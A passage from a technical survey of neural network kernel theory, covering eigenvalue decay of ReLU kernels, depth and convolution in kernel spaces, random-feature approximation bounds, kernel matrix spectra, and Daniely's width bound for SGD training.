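On the circle we can compute the eigenvalues by hand. With $\rho = \cos\theta$, the kernel of one ReLU layer is $[\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta]/\pi$, and

$$\mu_k = \frac1\pi \int_0^\pi \hat\sigma(\cos\theta) \cos k\theta \, d\theta = \frac{4}{\pi^2 (k^2-1)^2} \quad \text{for even } k.$$

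For $k = 1$ the eigenvalue is $1/4$, and for larger odd $k$ it is zero, consistent with the missing odd powers. For even $k \geq 2$, the wave $\cos k\theta$ has norm $\pi(k^2-1)/(2\sqrt2)$, which is 3.3 for $k=2$, 17 for $k=4$ and 110 for $k=10$. Doubling the frequency multiplies the norm by about 4 and the number of examples guaranteed to suffice by about 16.

In $d$ dimensions the even eigenvalues decay as $k^{-d-2}$, a result that *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) recovers from a more general theorem. The norm of a harmonic of fixed size therefore grows as $k^{d/2+1}$. Apart from the restriction on odd functions, the kernel space consists of the functions whose derivatives up to order $d/2 + 1$ have finite mean square. This condition is mild on a circle but extreme for images of 28 by 28 pixels, where $d = 784$ and the order is 393. The kernel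 can still approximate rougher functions, but the norm keeps growing as the approximation improves.

### Deep equals shallow for the ReLU

One might expect a deeper network to have a richer kernel space. Bietti and Bach proved that for fully connected ReLU networks it essentially does not. Their theorem derives the decay of the eigenvalues from how the kernel behaves near its endpoints, where the two inputs coincide or are opposite. Near $\rho = 1$, the ReLU's dual is

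$$\hat\sigma(1-t) = 1 - t + c\,t^{3/2} + \dots, \qquad c = \frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}.$$

Whole powers of $t$ do not affect the rate of decay. If the first fractional power is $t^\nu$, the eigenvalues decay as $k^{-d-2\nu+1}$, and $\nu = 3/2$ gives the rate $k^{-d-2}$. A second layer means substituting this expansion into itself:

$$\hat\sigma(\hat\sigma(1-t)) = 1 - t + 2c\,t^{3/2} + \dots$$

The exponent is the same, but the coefficient has doubled. Each further layer adds another $c$ to the coefficient, so it grows in proportion to depth, while the decay remains $k^{-d-2}$ at every fixed depth. From the second hidden layer on, the odd frequencies decay at the same rate.

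If the eigenvalues of two kernels decay at the same rate and none of them is zero, the kernels have the same function space, and their norms differ by at most a constant factor. All ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, and those with a single hidden layer and random biases, therefore share one kernel space. The tangent kernel behaves in the same way, but its eigenvalues decay more slowly, as $k^{-d}$, at every depth. Bietti and Bach conclude that the kernel view cannot explain the benefits of depth in fully connected networks.

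The constant factor can still matter in practice. The bound on the norm of $(u\cdot x)^3$ is 16.0 for one layer with a small bias and 5.85 for two layers with no bias, although both kernels have the same function space. The theorem is also consistent with the degeneration of very deep kernels, because it describes the limit of high frequency at a fixed depth. As depth grows, the factor relating the kernel's norms to those of a shallow kernel grows without limit.

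The differences were tiny at moderate depths in their experiments. They ran kernel ridge regression on 50,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got 98.60% test accuracy with one hidden layer and 98.65% to 98.67% with two to four. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing, they got 90.75% with one hidden layer and 90.87% to 90.89% with two to four. They think the missing odd frequencies probably explain why the single layer did slightly worse. Digits are evidently much easier than uniformly random inputs. If the theorem for uniform inputs applied here, with 784 pixels and 50,000 examples, the kernel could learn little more than a linear function of the pixels, which could not classify digits this well.

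### Activations for which depth matters

The argument for the ReLU depends on the exponent $3/2$ staying the same under composition. For the step function, the expansion near $\rho = 1$ begins $1 - \frac{\sqrt2}{\pi} t^{1/2}$, and substituting it into itself turns $t^{1/2}$ into $t^{1/4}$. Each additional layer halves the exponent, so the eigenvalues decay more slowly with depth and the space includes rougher functions. Bietti and Bach caution that this benefit of depth is hard to exploit beyond fixed random weights, since the gradient with respect to the hidden weights is zero.

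*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) works out the kernel spaces for most common activations. These spaces depend on the activation's smoothness $s$, the order of the first derivative that jumps at zero, counting the function itself as order 0. The ReLU has $s = 1$ because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Leaky ReLU and SELU also have $s = 1$, while CELU, a smoothed variant of the ReLU, has $s = 2$. For finite $s \ge 1$, the kernel space of a network with random biases consists of the functions with $d/2 + s$ derivatives of finite mean square, whatever the depth. Without biases, the same holds for networks with at least two hidden layers, unless the activation is even or odd.

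If the activation is a polynomial of degree $m$ and the biases are random, the kernel space of a network with $L$ hidden layers consists of all polynomials of degree at most $m^L$. With a quadratic activation, the maximum degree is 2 for one hidden layer and 8 for three.

With biases, the kernel spaces of infinitely smooth activations such as tanh and GELU contain every polynomial. But the eigenvalues decay faster than any power of $k$, so high frequencies increase a function's kernel norm even more than they do for the ReLU. Holzmüller and Schölpple leave open whether networks of different depths have the same space for these activations.

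### Composition in random-kernel networks

Composition can lower the norm of a function that is itself a composition, if the distribution of the random weights suits that function. In *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models*, Tian (2025) studies features of the form $\max(0, K(a, x) + b)$, where $K$ is the exact kernel of one random ReLU layer and only $a$ and $b$ are random. The inner layer is therefore infinitely wide, and training fits only the coefficients of the outer features.

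The target depends on $x$ through its similarity $K(v,x)$ to a fixed unit vector $v$. As $x$ moves in a straight line from 0 to $v$, this similarity rises by $\Delta$, and the target climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Three outer features reproduce the target exactly, so its norm in the two-layer space is at most $8\sqrt3/\Delta$. In the one-layer space, the absolute slope of a function along the line is at most its norm times $\sigma_v$, the root mean square of the first-layer weights in the direction $v$. If $m$ is the smallest slope of $K(v,x)$ along the line, the target's absolute slope is at least $2m/\Delta$ almost everywhere. A close one-layer approximation therefore needs a norm of at least about $2m/(\sigma_v\Delta)$. A large enough bias $B$ in the weight distribution makes $m$ arbitrarily large.

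This does not conflict with Bietti and Bach's result, which applies to random weights whose distribution favours no direction. Tian's distribution puts extra probability on the direction $v$ and on the three thresholds that the target uses, so it builds information about the target into the features before training.

The size of the gain is also doubtful. Tian claims that the one-layer network needs more random features by a factor that grows without limit as $B$ increases. But the kernels are not normalised, and a larger kernel gives every function a smaller norm. The one-layer kernel grows like $B^2$ and the two-layer kernel like $B^4$. If they are rescaled to the same size, the gap between the norms no longer grows with $B$. Tian overlooks this in the proof by treating a variance constant as fixed when it grows with $B$.

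### Locality and pooling in convolutional kernels

Convolution changes the kernel space much more than extra fully connected layers do. Place the $d$ coordinates of the input on a ring and let $x_{(i)}$ be the window of $q$ neighbouring coordinates that starts at position $i$. One convolutional layer with a linear readout has the kernel

$$\kappa(x,y) = \frac1d \sum_{i=1}^{d} h\!\left(\frac{x_{(i)} \cdot y_{(i)}}{q}\right),$$

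where $h$ is the dual activation. The tangent kernel has the same form with a different $h$, and the analysis of Misiakiewicz and Mei covers both. For inputs of $+1$s and $-1$s, the kernel space contains exactly the sums of functions that each depend on a single window, provided that no coefficient of $h$ on the windows vanishes. With $d = 30$ and $q = 10$, this space has 15,361 dimensions, while the space of all functions on the inputs has more than a billion. A product of coordinates that fits into many windows also has a smaller norm than one that barely fits into a single window.

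Convolutional networks often add pooling, which averages the layer's outputs over $\omega$ neighbouring positions before the readout. Misiakiewicz and Mei compared how many examples kernel ridge regression needs to learn a degree-$\ell$ polynomial that applies the same function to every window and sums the results. The last column shows the predicted scale for $d = 30$, $q = 10$, $\omega = 5$ and $\ell = 3$, without constant factors.

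| Kernel | Examples needed | Cubic example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $d^\ell$ | 27,000 |
| Full-size windows, pooling over all positions | $d^{\ell-1}$ | 900 |
| Convolutional | $d\,q^{\ell-1}$ | 3,000 |
| Convolutional, local pooling | $d\,q^{\ell-1}/\omega$ | 600 |
| Convolutional, pooling over all positions | $q^{\ell-1}$ | 100 |

They tested these predictions on the sum of all products $x_i x_{i+1} x_{i+2}$, and the errors fell in the predicted order, at close to the predicted numbers of examples. When they gave the terms alternating signs, the fully connected and convolutional kernels without pooling did as well as before, but local pooling did worse. Pooling over all positions failed completely because its kernel space contains only functions that do not change when the input is shifted. Pooling is therefore an assumption about the target, and it raises the norm of any function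 that varies quickly with position.

Locality matters more than pooling. Pooling over all positions saves a factor of $d$ once, while small windows replace $d$ by $q$ in every degree after the first. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) reached the same conclusion for continuous inputs in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*. Their targets are sums of random functions of small patches, where $\alpha$ measures how smooth these functions are. When the kernel's windows are at least as large as the target's patches and the smoothness parameters of the target and kernel satisfy a mild condition, the test error after $N$ examples falls as $N^{-\alpha/s}$, where $s$ is the kernel's window size. The exponent does not depend on the dimension of the whole input or on whether shift invariance is built into the kernel.

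A random ReLU network of infinite width has $\alpha = 3$, so halving the error takes 2 times as many examples for windows of size 3, 8 times as many for windows of size 9, and $2^{100}$ times as many for a fully connected kernel on 300 inputs. The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but Favero and colleagues confirmed the exponents numerically and proved similar ones for a suitably decreasing ridge penalty, under an assumption about the kernel's features. The formula contains the kernel's window size, not the target's patch size. If the target uses patches of 3 coordinates and the kernel has windows of 9, the kernel learns at the slow rate for 9, because most coordinates in each window are irrelevant and the kernel cannot adapt to that.

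A single convolutional layer with a linear readout cannot represent interactions between distant parts of an input, but adding a second layer helps. In *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, Bietti (2021) derived the kernel space for a second layer with a quadratic kernel. This space contains sums of functions of pairs of patches, and the sizes of the second layer's windows and the first layer's pooling determine how far apart the two patches can be. On CIFAR-10, a two-layer kernel with exponential dual activations reached 87.9% test accuracy, compared with 86.9% when the second layer was quadratic and 80.9% when it was linear, which leaves only one nonlinear layer. Most of the gain from the second layer thus came from interactions between pairs of patches, which the one-layer kernel space does not contain at any norm.

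## How many random neurons approximate the kernel

A random network of width $n$ estimates its conjugate kernel by averaging over the $n$ neurons of its last hidden layer. With one ReLU layer and two orthogonal inputs, the exact value is $1/\pi \approx 0.318$. Each neuron contributes the product of its two outputs, $\sigma(X)\sigma(Y)$, where $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal variables. This product has mean $1/\pi$ and mean square $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(Y)^2] = 1$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 - 1/\pi^2} \approx 0.95$. The average over $n$ neurons is typically off by $0.95/\sqrt n$, so each further correct digit takes 100 times as many neurons. The typical error is about 0.03 at width 1,000 and 0.003 at width 100,000.

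A second layer of the same width adds its own error to the error carried over from the first. To first order, the variance of the two-layer estimate is $0.90/n$ from the first layer plus $1.78/n$ from the second. At width 1,000, the typical error is therefore 0.052, for an exact kernel value of 0.494.

### How errors pass from layer to layer

Daniely and colleagues bound the error at any depth by following it through the skeleton node by node. Once we fix the layers below a node, its $n$ neurons are independent, so their average product is close to its expectation. But that expectation comes from the estimated kernel values below, which already contain errors. If the dual activation magnifies an error by a factor of at most $\beta$, and the fresh sampling error at each node is at most $s$, the total error after $L$ layers is at most

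$$s\,(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^{L-1}).$$

In a finite network, an input's similarity to itself also fluctuates around 1, so $\beta$ has to cover errors in these self-similarities too.

For the ReLU, the sensitivities to all these errors add up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\pi} + \frac{\pi - \arccos\rho}{\pi},$$

which rises from 0 at $\rho = -1$ to 1 at $\rho = 1$. So $\beta$ is essentially 1, and errors add up from layer to layer without multiplying. For a fixed pair of inputs, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the kernel with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

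$$n \ge c\, \frac{L^2 \log(|S|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of nodes other than inputs and $c$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The theorem also requires $\epsilon$ to be below about $1/L$. Away from the exact values $\beta$ is slightly more than 1, and only small errors keep its powers under control.

The other theorem covers normalised activations that, together with their first two derivatives, never exceed a constant $C$ in absolute value. Here the proof only gives $\beta \le 2C^2$, and the sufficient width is

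$$n \ge \frac{(4C^4)^{L+1} \log(8|S|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For the normalised tanh, $C$ is about 1.59, so each additional layer multiplies this width by 26. With three layers, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the width is about 340 million neurons. The proof establishes the result with $2(4C^4)^L$ in place of $(4C^4)^{L+1}$, which lowers the width to 27 million. These widths are sufficient, but no result shows that tanh networks need them. Daniely and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on depth is necessary, and conjecture that many other activations behave as well as the ReLU.

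To cover all pairs among $N$ examples at once, it is enough to replace $\delta$ by $\delta/N^2$, which adds only $2\log N$ to the logarithm. Another practical advantage of the ReLU is that multiplying the variance of all the weights by a constant only rescales the features. With most other activations, a slightly wrong variance changes more than the kernel's scale, and in a deep network the change can be large.

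### From similarities to functions

A second pair of theorems describes what a random network can represent when only its readout changes. Suppose the loss has slope at most 1 in the prediction. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability over the hidden weights, for every function of kernel norm at most $M$ there is a readout of length at most $\sqrt2 M$ on the features $z^L(x)/\sqrt n$ whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. The converse also holds, so the random network and the kernel space contain nearly the same functions. These theorems don't establish whether SGD on all layers finds functions this good.

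The sufficient width now grows as $M^4/\epsilon^4$ and depends on depth as before. For the ReLU, it also depends logarithmically on the number of distinct examples that can occur.

The fourth power and the $\sqrt2$ both come from how the proof transfers a function from one kernel to the other. Let $\eta$ be the largest error in the kernel values on a sample of inputs $x_i$. A function of norm $M$ can be approximated on the sample by $\sum_i c_i\, \kappa(x_i, x)$, with average error $\sqrt\eta M$ and coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most $M/\sqrt\eta$. If we keep these coefficients and replace $\kappa$ by the network's estimate, each value changes by at most $\eta \cdot M/\sqrt\eta = \sqrt\eta M$. The squared norm grows by at most $\eta\,(M/\sqrt\eta)^2 = M^2$, from $M^2$ to $2M^2$, so the new norm is at most $\sqrt2 M$. Including the sampling errors, the loss rises by at most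 $4\sqrt\eta M$. An accuracy of $\epsilon$ therefore requires $\eta = \epsilon^2/(16M^2)$, and since the width grows as $1/\eta^2$, it grows as $(M/\epsilon)^4$.

For $M = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this requires kernel values accurate to about 0.000006, which would take a single ReLU layer some 23 billion neurons. *Random Features for Compositional Kernels* (Daniely, Frostig and colleagues, 2017) gives a much better bound for independently drawn features by approximating the function directly. Any function in the kernel space is an average $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[g(\omega)\,\psi(\omega, x)]$ over random features $\psi(\omega, \cdot)$, where $g$ has mean square $\|f\|^2$. Replacing this average by a mean over $D$ draws gives an expected squared error of at most $A^2M^2/D$ if no feature exceeds $A$ in absolute value. With $A = 1$, the same example takes 10,000 features. The argument covers a single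 random layer with a bounded activation, but it does not carry over directly to deeper networks because their last-layer neurons all depend on the same random layers below.

### Sampling features without running a network

One can also draw independent features for a deep kernel without building the network. Kar and Karnick (2012) did this in *Random Feature Maps for Dot Product Kernels* for kernels of the form $\sum_k b_k (x \cdot y)^k$. For each feature, they draw a degree $k$ at random and multiply $k$ random projections of the input. Each projection is a sum of all the input coordinates with random coefficients of $+1$ or $-1$.

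The algorithm in *Random Features for Compositional Kernels* follows the skeleton instead and reads very few coordinates. It starts at the output node and draws a degree $k$ with probability $b_k$, the coefficient of $\rho^k$ in that node's dual activation. It then picks an incoming node at random $k$ times, draws a feature for each by the same procedure, and multiplies the results. At an input node it returns a simple feature of that coordinate, which is the coordinate itself if its value is $+1$ or $-1$. This procedure mirrors the kernel's recursion because picking a node at random averages the incoming kernels, and multiplying independent features multiplies their kernels.

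For one ReLU layer, a sampled feature is the constant 1 with probability 0.318, a single coordinate with probability 0.5, a product of two draws with probability 0.159, and a longer product otherwise. A feature uses $\hat\sigma'(1)$ draws on average in one layer and at most $\hat\sigma'(1)^L$ in $L$ layers, if every node has the same activation. For the ReLU, the slope $\hat\sigma'(1)$ is 1, so the average is one coordinate per feature at any depth and input size. Producing 1,000 features takes about 2.1 million multiplications in a fully connected network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of width 1,000, but only about 1,000 coordinate look-ups with sampling. With the quadratic activation, whose slope is 2, a three-layer feature is a product of eight coordinates.

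The sampled features can also be more accurate than the random network. When every input entry is $+1$ or $-1$, so is every feature, and a single feature's estimate of $\kappa(x,y)$ therefore has standard deviation $\sqrt{1 - \kappa(x,y)^2}$. For orthogonal inputs and one ReLU layer, this standard deviation is 0.95, the same as for a neuron. With two layers it falls to 0.87, so 1,000 features give an error of about 0.027, half that of the random network. The error bound for Rahimi and Recht's sinusoids also holds for these features at any depth.

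Daniely and colleagues tested the sampler on batches of CIFAR-10 images with a Gaussian kernel and a deep convolutional one. It approximated both more closely than baselines using Rahimi and Recht's sinusoids, partly because it often draws the same feature more than once, and merging duplicates leaves room for new ones. The method suits binary coordinates and pixel brightnesses coded as points on a circle. They proved that for general unit vectors in $d \ge 3$ dimensions, any random feature for the dot product must sometimes be as large as $\sqrt{d/2}$. Multiplying several such features makes the estimates much noisier.

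### Matching the predictions of kernel regression

Random features can predict as well as the exact kernel even when they approximate its values only roughly. Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, proved that with about $\sqrt N \log N$ features for $N$ examples, ridge regression comes within order $1/\sqrt N$ of the best squared error in the kernel space, the same guarantee as full kernel ridge regression. For a million examples, $\sqrt N \log N$ is about 14,000, ignoring constants. Up to logarithms, the computing time falls from order $N^3$ to $N^2$ and the memory from $N^2$ to $N^{1.5}$.

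Earlier guarantees required a number of features proportional to $N$. The new guarantee holds for the squared loss when the kernel space contains a best predictor and the features are bounded. ReLU features with normal weights are unbounded. For a single layer, drawing the weight vectors from a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ instead gives the same kernel and makes the features bounded on unit inputs.

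*On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (Wang, 2026) extends the theory to targets outside the kernel space. The kernel's $i$-th largest eigenvalue decays as $i^{-1/\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The target has smoothness $r$ if dividing its component along each eigenfunction by the corresponding eigenvalue raised to the power $r$ gives a function with finite mean square. A target with $r \ge 1/2$ belongs to the kernel space, and one with a smaller $r$ may not. The best possible squared error is of order $N^{-2r/(2r+\gamma)}$. For $\gamma = 1/2$, the required numbers of features, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, are as follows.

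| Smoothness $r$ | Squared error | Features, plain sampling | Features, best adapted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $N^{-0.80}$ | $N^{0.60}$ | $N^{0.60}$ |
| 0.5 | $N^{-0.67}$ | $N^{0.67}$ | $N^{0.33}$ |
| 0.25 | $N^{-0.50}$ | $N$ | $N^{0.50}$ |
| 0.1 | $N^{-0.29}$ | $N^{1.43}$ | $N^{0.71}$ |

Earlier theory stopped at $2r + \gamma = 1$, the third row. Wang extends it past this point for kernels whose eigenfunctions have no sharp peaks, and shows that the same rates hold if the label noise has only a finite third moment, given enough examples. In the last row, plain sampling needs more features than examples, which defeats the purpose of random features. Adapted sampling avoids this by drawing the features from a distribution matched to the kernel and the inputs, but that distribution is usually unknown.

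Random features may save little computation for the conjugate kernel in high dimension. For one ReLU layer with random biases and inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the eigenvalue decay that Bietti and Bach derived gives $\gamma = (d-1)/(d+2)$, which is 0.97 for inputs with 100 coordinates. If the target has only three derivatives with finite mean square, $r$ is about 0.03 and plain sampling requires about $N^{0.97}$ features. Random features also don't reduce the very large number of examples required to learn such a target.

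### When the width is comparable to the number of examples

An estimated kernel matrix can be inaccurate even when each of its entries is accurate. Take $N$ orthogonal inputs and an activation whose average output is zero, so that the exact kernel matrix is the identity and all its eigenvalues equal 1. At width $n$ each entry is off by only about $1/\sqrt n$, but the errors in all $N^2$ entries together can shift the eigenvalues by much more. For large $N$ and $n$, the nonzero eigenvalues of the estimated matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which spreads them from $(1 - \sqrt{N/n})^2$ to $(1 + \sqrt{N/n})^2$. If the width equals the number of inputs, this interval runs from 0 to 4. At a width of $100N$, it still runs from 0.81 to 1.21.

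In *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, Fan and Wang (2020) derived the eigenvalue distribution for several layers whose widths grow in proportion to $N$. Each layer changes the distribution in two steps. First, an eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $(1 - b^2) + b^2\lambda$, where $b = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X)]$, as it would under the exact kernel, because the dual activation for nearly orthogonal inputs is about $b^2\rho$ off the diagonal and 1 on it. The finite width then spreads the eigenvalues out, by the same mechanism as in the example. If $b = 0$, the resulting distribution does not depend on the inputs.

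The theorem requires nearly orthogonal inputs and a smooth activation with mean zero, which excludes the plain ReLU. Still, its predictions agreed with the spectra that Fan and Wang computed for CIFAR-10 images. Chouard (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent of the Conjugate Kernel matrix associated to Artificial Neural Networks*, added random biases and bounded the error at finite size. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) extends this type of analysis to learning with several random layers.

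The spread of the eigenvalues affects predictions because regression divides by them. Without a ridge penalty, eigenvalues close to 0 greatly amplify the noise in the labels, and they appear when the width is close to $N$. Fan and Wang relate such spectra to double descent, in which the test error peaks near that width and falls again beyond it. A penalty removes this problem, which also roughly explains why $\sqrt N \log N$ features can suffice. In the setting of Rudi and Rosasco, the penalty adds $\sqrt N$ to every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. With 10,000 examples and 921 features, the spurious eigenvalues are at most about 18 by the Marchenko–Pastur formula, well below the penalty of 100.

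*Eigen Analysis of Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Han and Yang, 2025) proves that when inputs come from several normally distributed clusters, some eigenvalues can lie outside the bulk of the spectrum, and the corresponding eigenvectors reflect the clusters. A random network can therefore preserve cluster structure through several layers. This structure comes from the inputs alone, so it helps with prediction only if the labels follow the clusters.

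### Separating whole classes

Classification requires less than regression, since the readout only has to put the two classes on opposite sides of a hyperplane. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, proved that two random ReLU layers with random biases make this possible when each class is a finite union of closed convex pieces and any two pieces from opposite classes are a positive distance apart. The pieces may be unbounded, under a condition on the directions in which they extend to infinity. With high probability, the first layer makes each piece of the negative class linearly separable from the whole positive class. The second layer combines these separations into one, so that a linear readout classifies every point of both classes correctly, with a positive margin.

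If the rest of the geometry stays the same, the sufficient width of each layer grows at most linearly with the dimension of the classes. Earlier results for bounded classes needed widths up to exponential in the dimension, either in the single layer of a one-layer network or in the second layer of a two-layer network. Linear growth is the best possible in general. Liu and Yang give a family of classes in $r$ dimensions for which a 75% chance of success requires at least $3r/8$ neurons in each layer, because a narrower layer is likely to map two points from opposite classes to the same features.

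The Gaussian width is the more exact measure. It is the average extent of a set in a random direction, and the set here contains the directions from one class to the other. In experiments with four flat discs in 1,024 dimensions, arranged so that no hyperplane separates the classes, layers of 16 and 24 neurons succeeded in at least 95% of trials. This did not change when the dimension of the set of directions rose from 32 to 512 with its Gaussian width fixed. Raising the squared Gaussian width from 0.05 to 3 increased the required layer sizes from 8 and 12 neurons to 56 and 256.

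The theorem is weaker than these small networks suggest. The widths it requires grow exponentially with other quantities, such as the number of pieces and the ratio of their distance from the origin to the gap between them. The margin can also be positive but tiny, and then the readout has a large norm and may take very many examples to learn.

The condition on directions is also necessary. Consider three horizontal strips in the plane that start at $x_1 = 0$ and extend infinitely to the right. The negative class is the middle strip, where $|x_2| \le 1/2$, and the positive class is the two outer strips, where $1 \le |x_2| \le 2$. Far enough to the right, no neuron of a random network switches on or off as $x_2$ varies across the strips, so the features are an affine function of the input there. The features of $(t, 0)$ are therefore halfway between those of $(t, 1)$ and $(t, -1)$ for large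 $t$. A linear readout that is positive on both outer points must also be positive on the middle one, so random ReLU layers fail on these classes with probability one at any finite width and depth. Two neurons with chosen weights can separate the classes, since $\max(x_2, 0) + \max(-x_2, 0) - 3/4$ is positive on the outer strips and negative on the middle one.

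## Why stochastic gradient descent learns the kernel's functions

If SGD trained only the readout of a wide random network, it would almost certainly do about as well as any given function of moderate kernel norm. But SGD normally changes the hidden layers as well, which could spoil the features the readout uses. Daniely proved that this does not happen when the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough. To his knowledge, this was the first polynomial-time guarantee for standard training of networks with more than two layers.

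### The theorem

The theorem covers every architecture that a computation skeleton can describe, and every loss that is convex in the prediction and has slope at most 1. The hidden weights start random, as before, and the readout starts at zero. Each SGD step draws a fresh batch of any size and updates all the weights. Let $f_t$ be the network after $t$ steps and $\mathcal{L}(f)$ the expected loss of $f$ on a new example.

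For a ReLU network, choose a norm $M$, an accuracy $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and set

$$\eta = \frac{\eta'}{n} \ \text{ with } \ \eta' \lesssim \frac{\epsilon}{G^2}, \qquad T \gtrsim \frac{M^2}{\eta'\epsilon}, \qquad n \gtrsim \frac{G^4 M^2 (T\eta')^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|S|}{\epsilon\delta} + d.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps, $n$ the width, $|S|$ the number of nodes other than inputs and $d$ the length of the input vectors. The symbols $\lesssim$ and $\gtrsim$ hide universal constants. The number $G$ depends only on the architecture and limits how large the gradients can get. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights, there is a step $t \le T$ at which

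$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f_t)] \;\le\; \min_{\|h\| \le M} \mathcal{L}(h) + \epsilon.$$

The minimum is over functions $h$ of kernel norm at most $M$, and the expectation is over the training examples. The theorem assumes nothing about the distribution of the inputs or how the labels depend on them. If no such $h$ predicts the labels well, the guarantee is weak.

The required width grows with the fourth power of $G$. In a fully connected ReLU network whose input is a single unit vector, $G = 8^L$, so each hidden layer multiplies the required width by 4,096. At a depth of $\log_2 d$, $G^4$ is $d^{12}$, which is large but still polynomial, so Daniely claims polynomial time only for depths up to the logarithm of the input dimension.

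The good network appears at some step, not necessarily the last. Since the proof bounds the average loss over all steps, the network at a randomly chosen step also has low loss on average. This guarantee covers new examples because SGD draws a fresh batch at each step. If SGD reuses a fixed training set instead, the guarantee applies to the loss on that set, and it extends to new examples only if the set is large enough.

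Most networks in practice start with a random readout, and Daniely's theorem for that case is weaker. It covers classification with the logistic loss, requires smooth bounded activations, and assumes that functions of bounded kernel norm separate the classes with a margin. It guarantees success with a probability of only one quarter.

### How the proof works

After $t$ steps of SGD, the network computes $f_t(x) = w_t \cdot z_t(x)$, where $z_t(x)$ is the last hidden layer's output and $w_t$ is the readout. At initialisation, with high probability, there is a readout $w^*$ of length at most $2M/\sqrt n$ whose loss on the features $z_0$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best kernel function's loss. The rest of the proof compares SGD with $w^*$.

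Suppose first that the hidden layers are frozen. Let $\ell_t(w)$ be the loss of the readout $w$ on the batch at step $t$, and $g_t$ its gradient at $w_t$. One step of SGD changes the squared distance to $w^*$ as follows:

$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 = \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (w_t - w^*) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2.$$

Because $\ell_t$ is convex, $g_t \cdot (w_t - w^*)$ is at least $\ell_t(w_t) - \ell_t(w^*)$. So whenever the current readout does worse than $w^*$, the step moves it towards $w^*$, apart from the small last term. Adding up $T$ steps from $w_0 = 0$ gives

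$$\frac1T \sum_{t} \ell_t(w_t) \;\le\; \frac1T \sum_{t} \ell_t(w^*) + \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{2} \max_t \|g_t\|^2 .$$

The features have length of order $\sqrt n$, so $\|g_t\|$ is at most $G\sqrt n$. With $\eta = \eta'/n$, the two extra terms are at most $2M^2/(\eta' T)$ and $\eta' G^2/2$. The theorem's step size and number of steps make both terms of order $\epsilon$.

This calculation also explains why the readout starts at zero. A random initial readout has a length of about 1, so its squared distance from $w^*$ would be about 1 instead of $4M^2/n$. The number of steps would then have to grow in proportion to the width, and the hidden layers could drift over that many steps.

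The inequality comes from online convex optimisation, the study of learning when the loss function may change at every step. It holds for any sequence of convex functions, so it doesn't require the hidden layers to stay fixed. When SGD trains every layer, let $\ell_t(w)$ be the loss of the readout $w$ on the features at step $t$. SGD still updates the readout using the gradient of $\ell_t$, so the inequality still applies. It compares SGD with a fixed readout $w^*$ on changing features, and it remains to show that $w^*$ keeps a low loss as the features change.

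The gradient with respect to the hidden weights has length at most $G\sqrt n$, so one step moves these weights by at most $\eta' G/\sqrt n$. Moving the weights by some distance changes the features by at most $G\sqrt n$ times that distance. After $t$ steps, therefore,

$$\|z_t(x) - z_0(x)\| \le t\,\eta' G^2 .$$

This bound does not depend on the width, while the length of $w^*$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The predictions of $w^*$ change by at most the product of the two, which is of order $M T\eta' G^2/\sqrt n$. Requiring this to be below $\epsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the theorem's condition on the width.

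The proof establishes learning by showing that the features hardly change. It treats the training of the hidden layers only as a disturbance that must stay small, and no step uses a change in the features to improve the predictions.

### How wide the network must be

The theorem's condition on the width contains the number of steps. With the fewest steps it allows, $T\eta'$ is about $M^2/\epsilon$, and substituting this gives

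$$n \approx G^4\, M^2 \Big(\frac{M^2}{\epsilon}\Big)^2 \frac{1}{\epsilon^2} = G^4\, \frac{M^6}{\epsilon^4}.$$

For $M = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factor $M^6/\epsilon^4$ is $10^{10}$. One ReLU layer multiplies it by 4,096, to about $4 \times 10^{13}$ neurons, and a second layer multiplies it by 4,096 again. The number of steps is much smaller, of order $G^2M^2/\epsilon^2$, or 640,000 for one layer. With one example per step, this is 64 times the 10,000 examples that SGD needs on the kernel's own features.

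For a single hidden layer, much of this width comes from a loose bound in the proof. The gradient with respect to the hidden weights is proportional to the readout, which starts at zero. In $T$ steps the readout can reach a length of only about $M^2/(\epsilon\sqrt n)$, whereas the proof allows for a length of 2. With the smaller length, keeping the features nearly fixed requires only about $M^{5/2}/\epsilon^{3/2}$ neurons, ignoring constants, which is 10,000 in the example. Ensuring that a good readout exists at initialisation then requires at least as many neurons as limiting the drift of the features.

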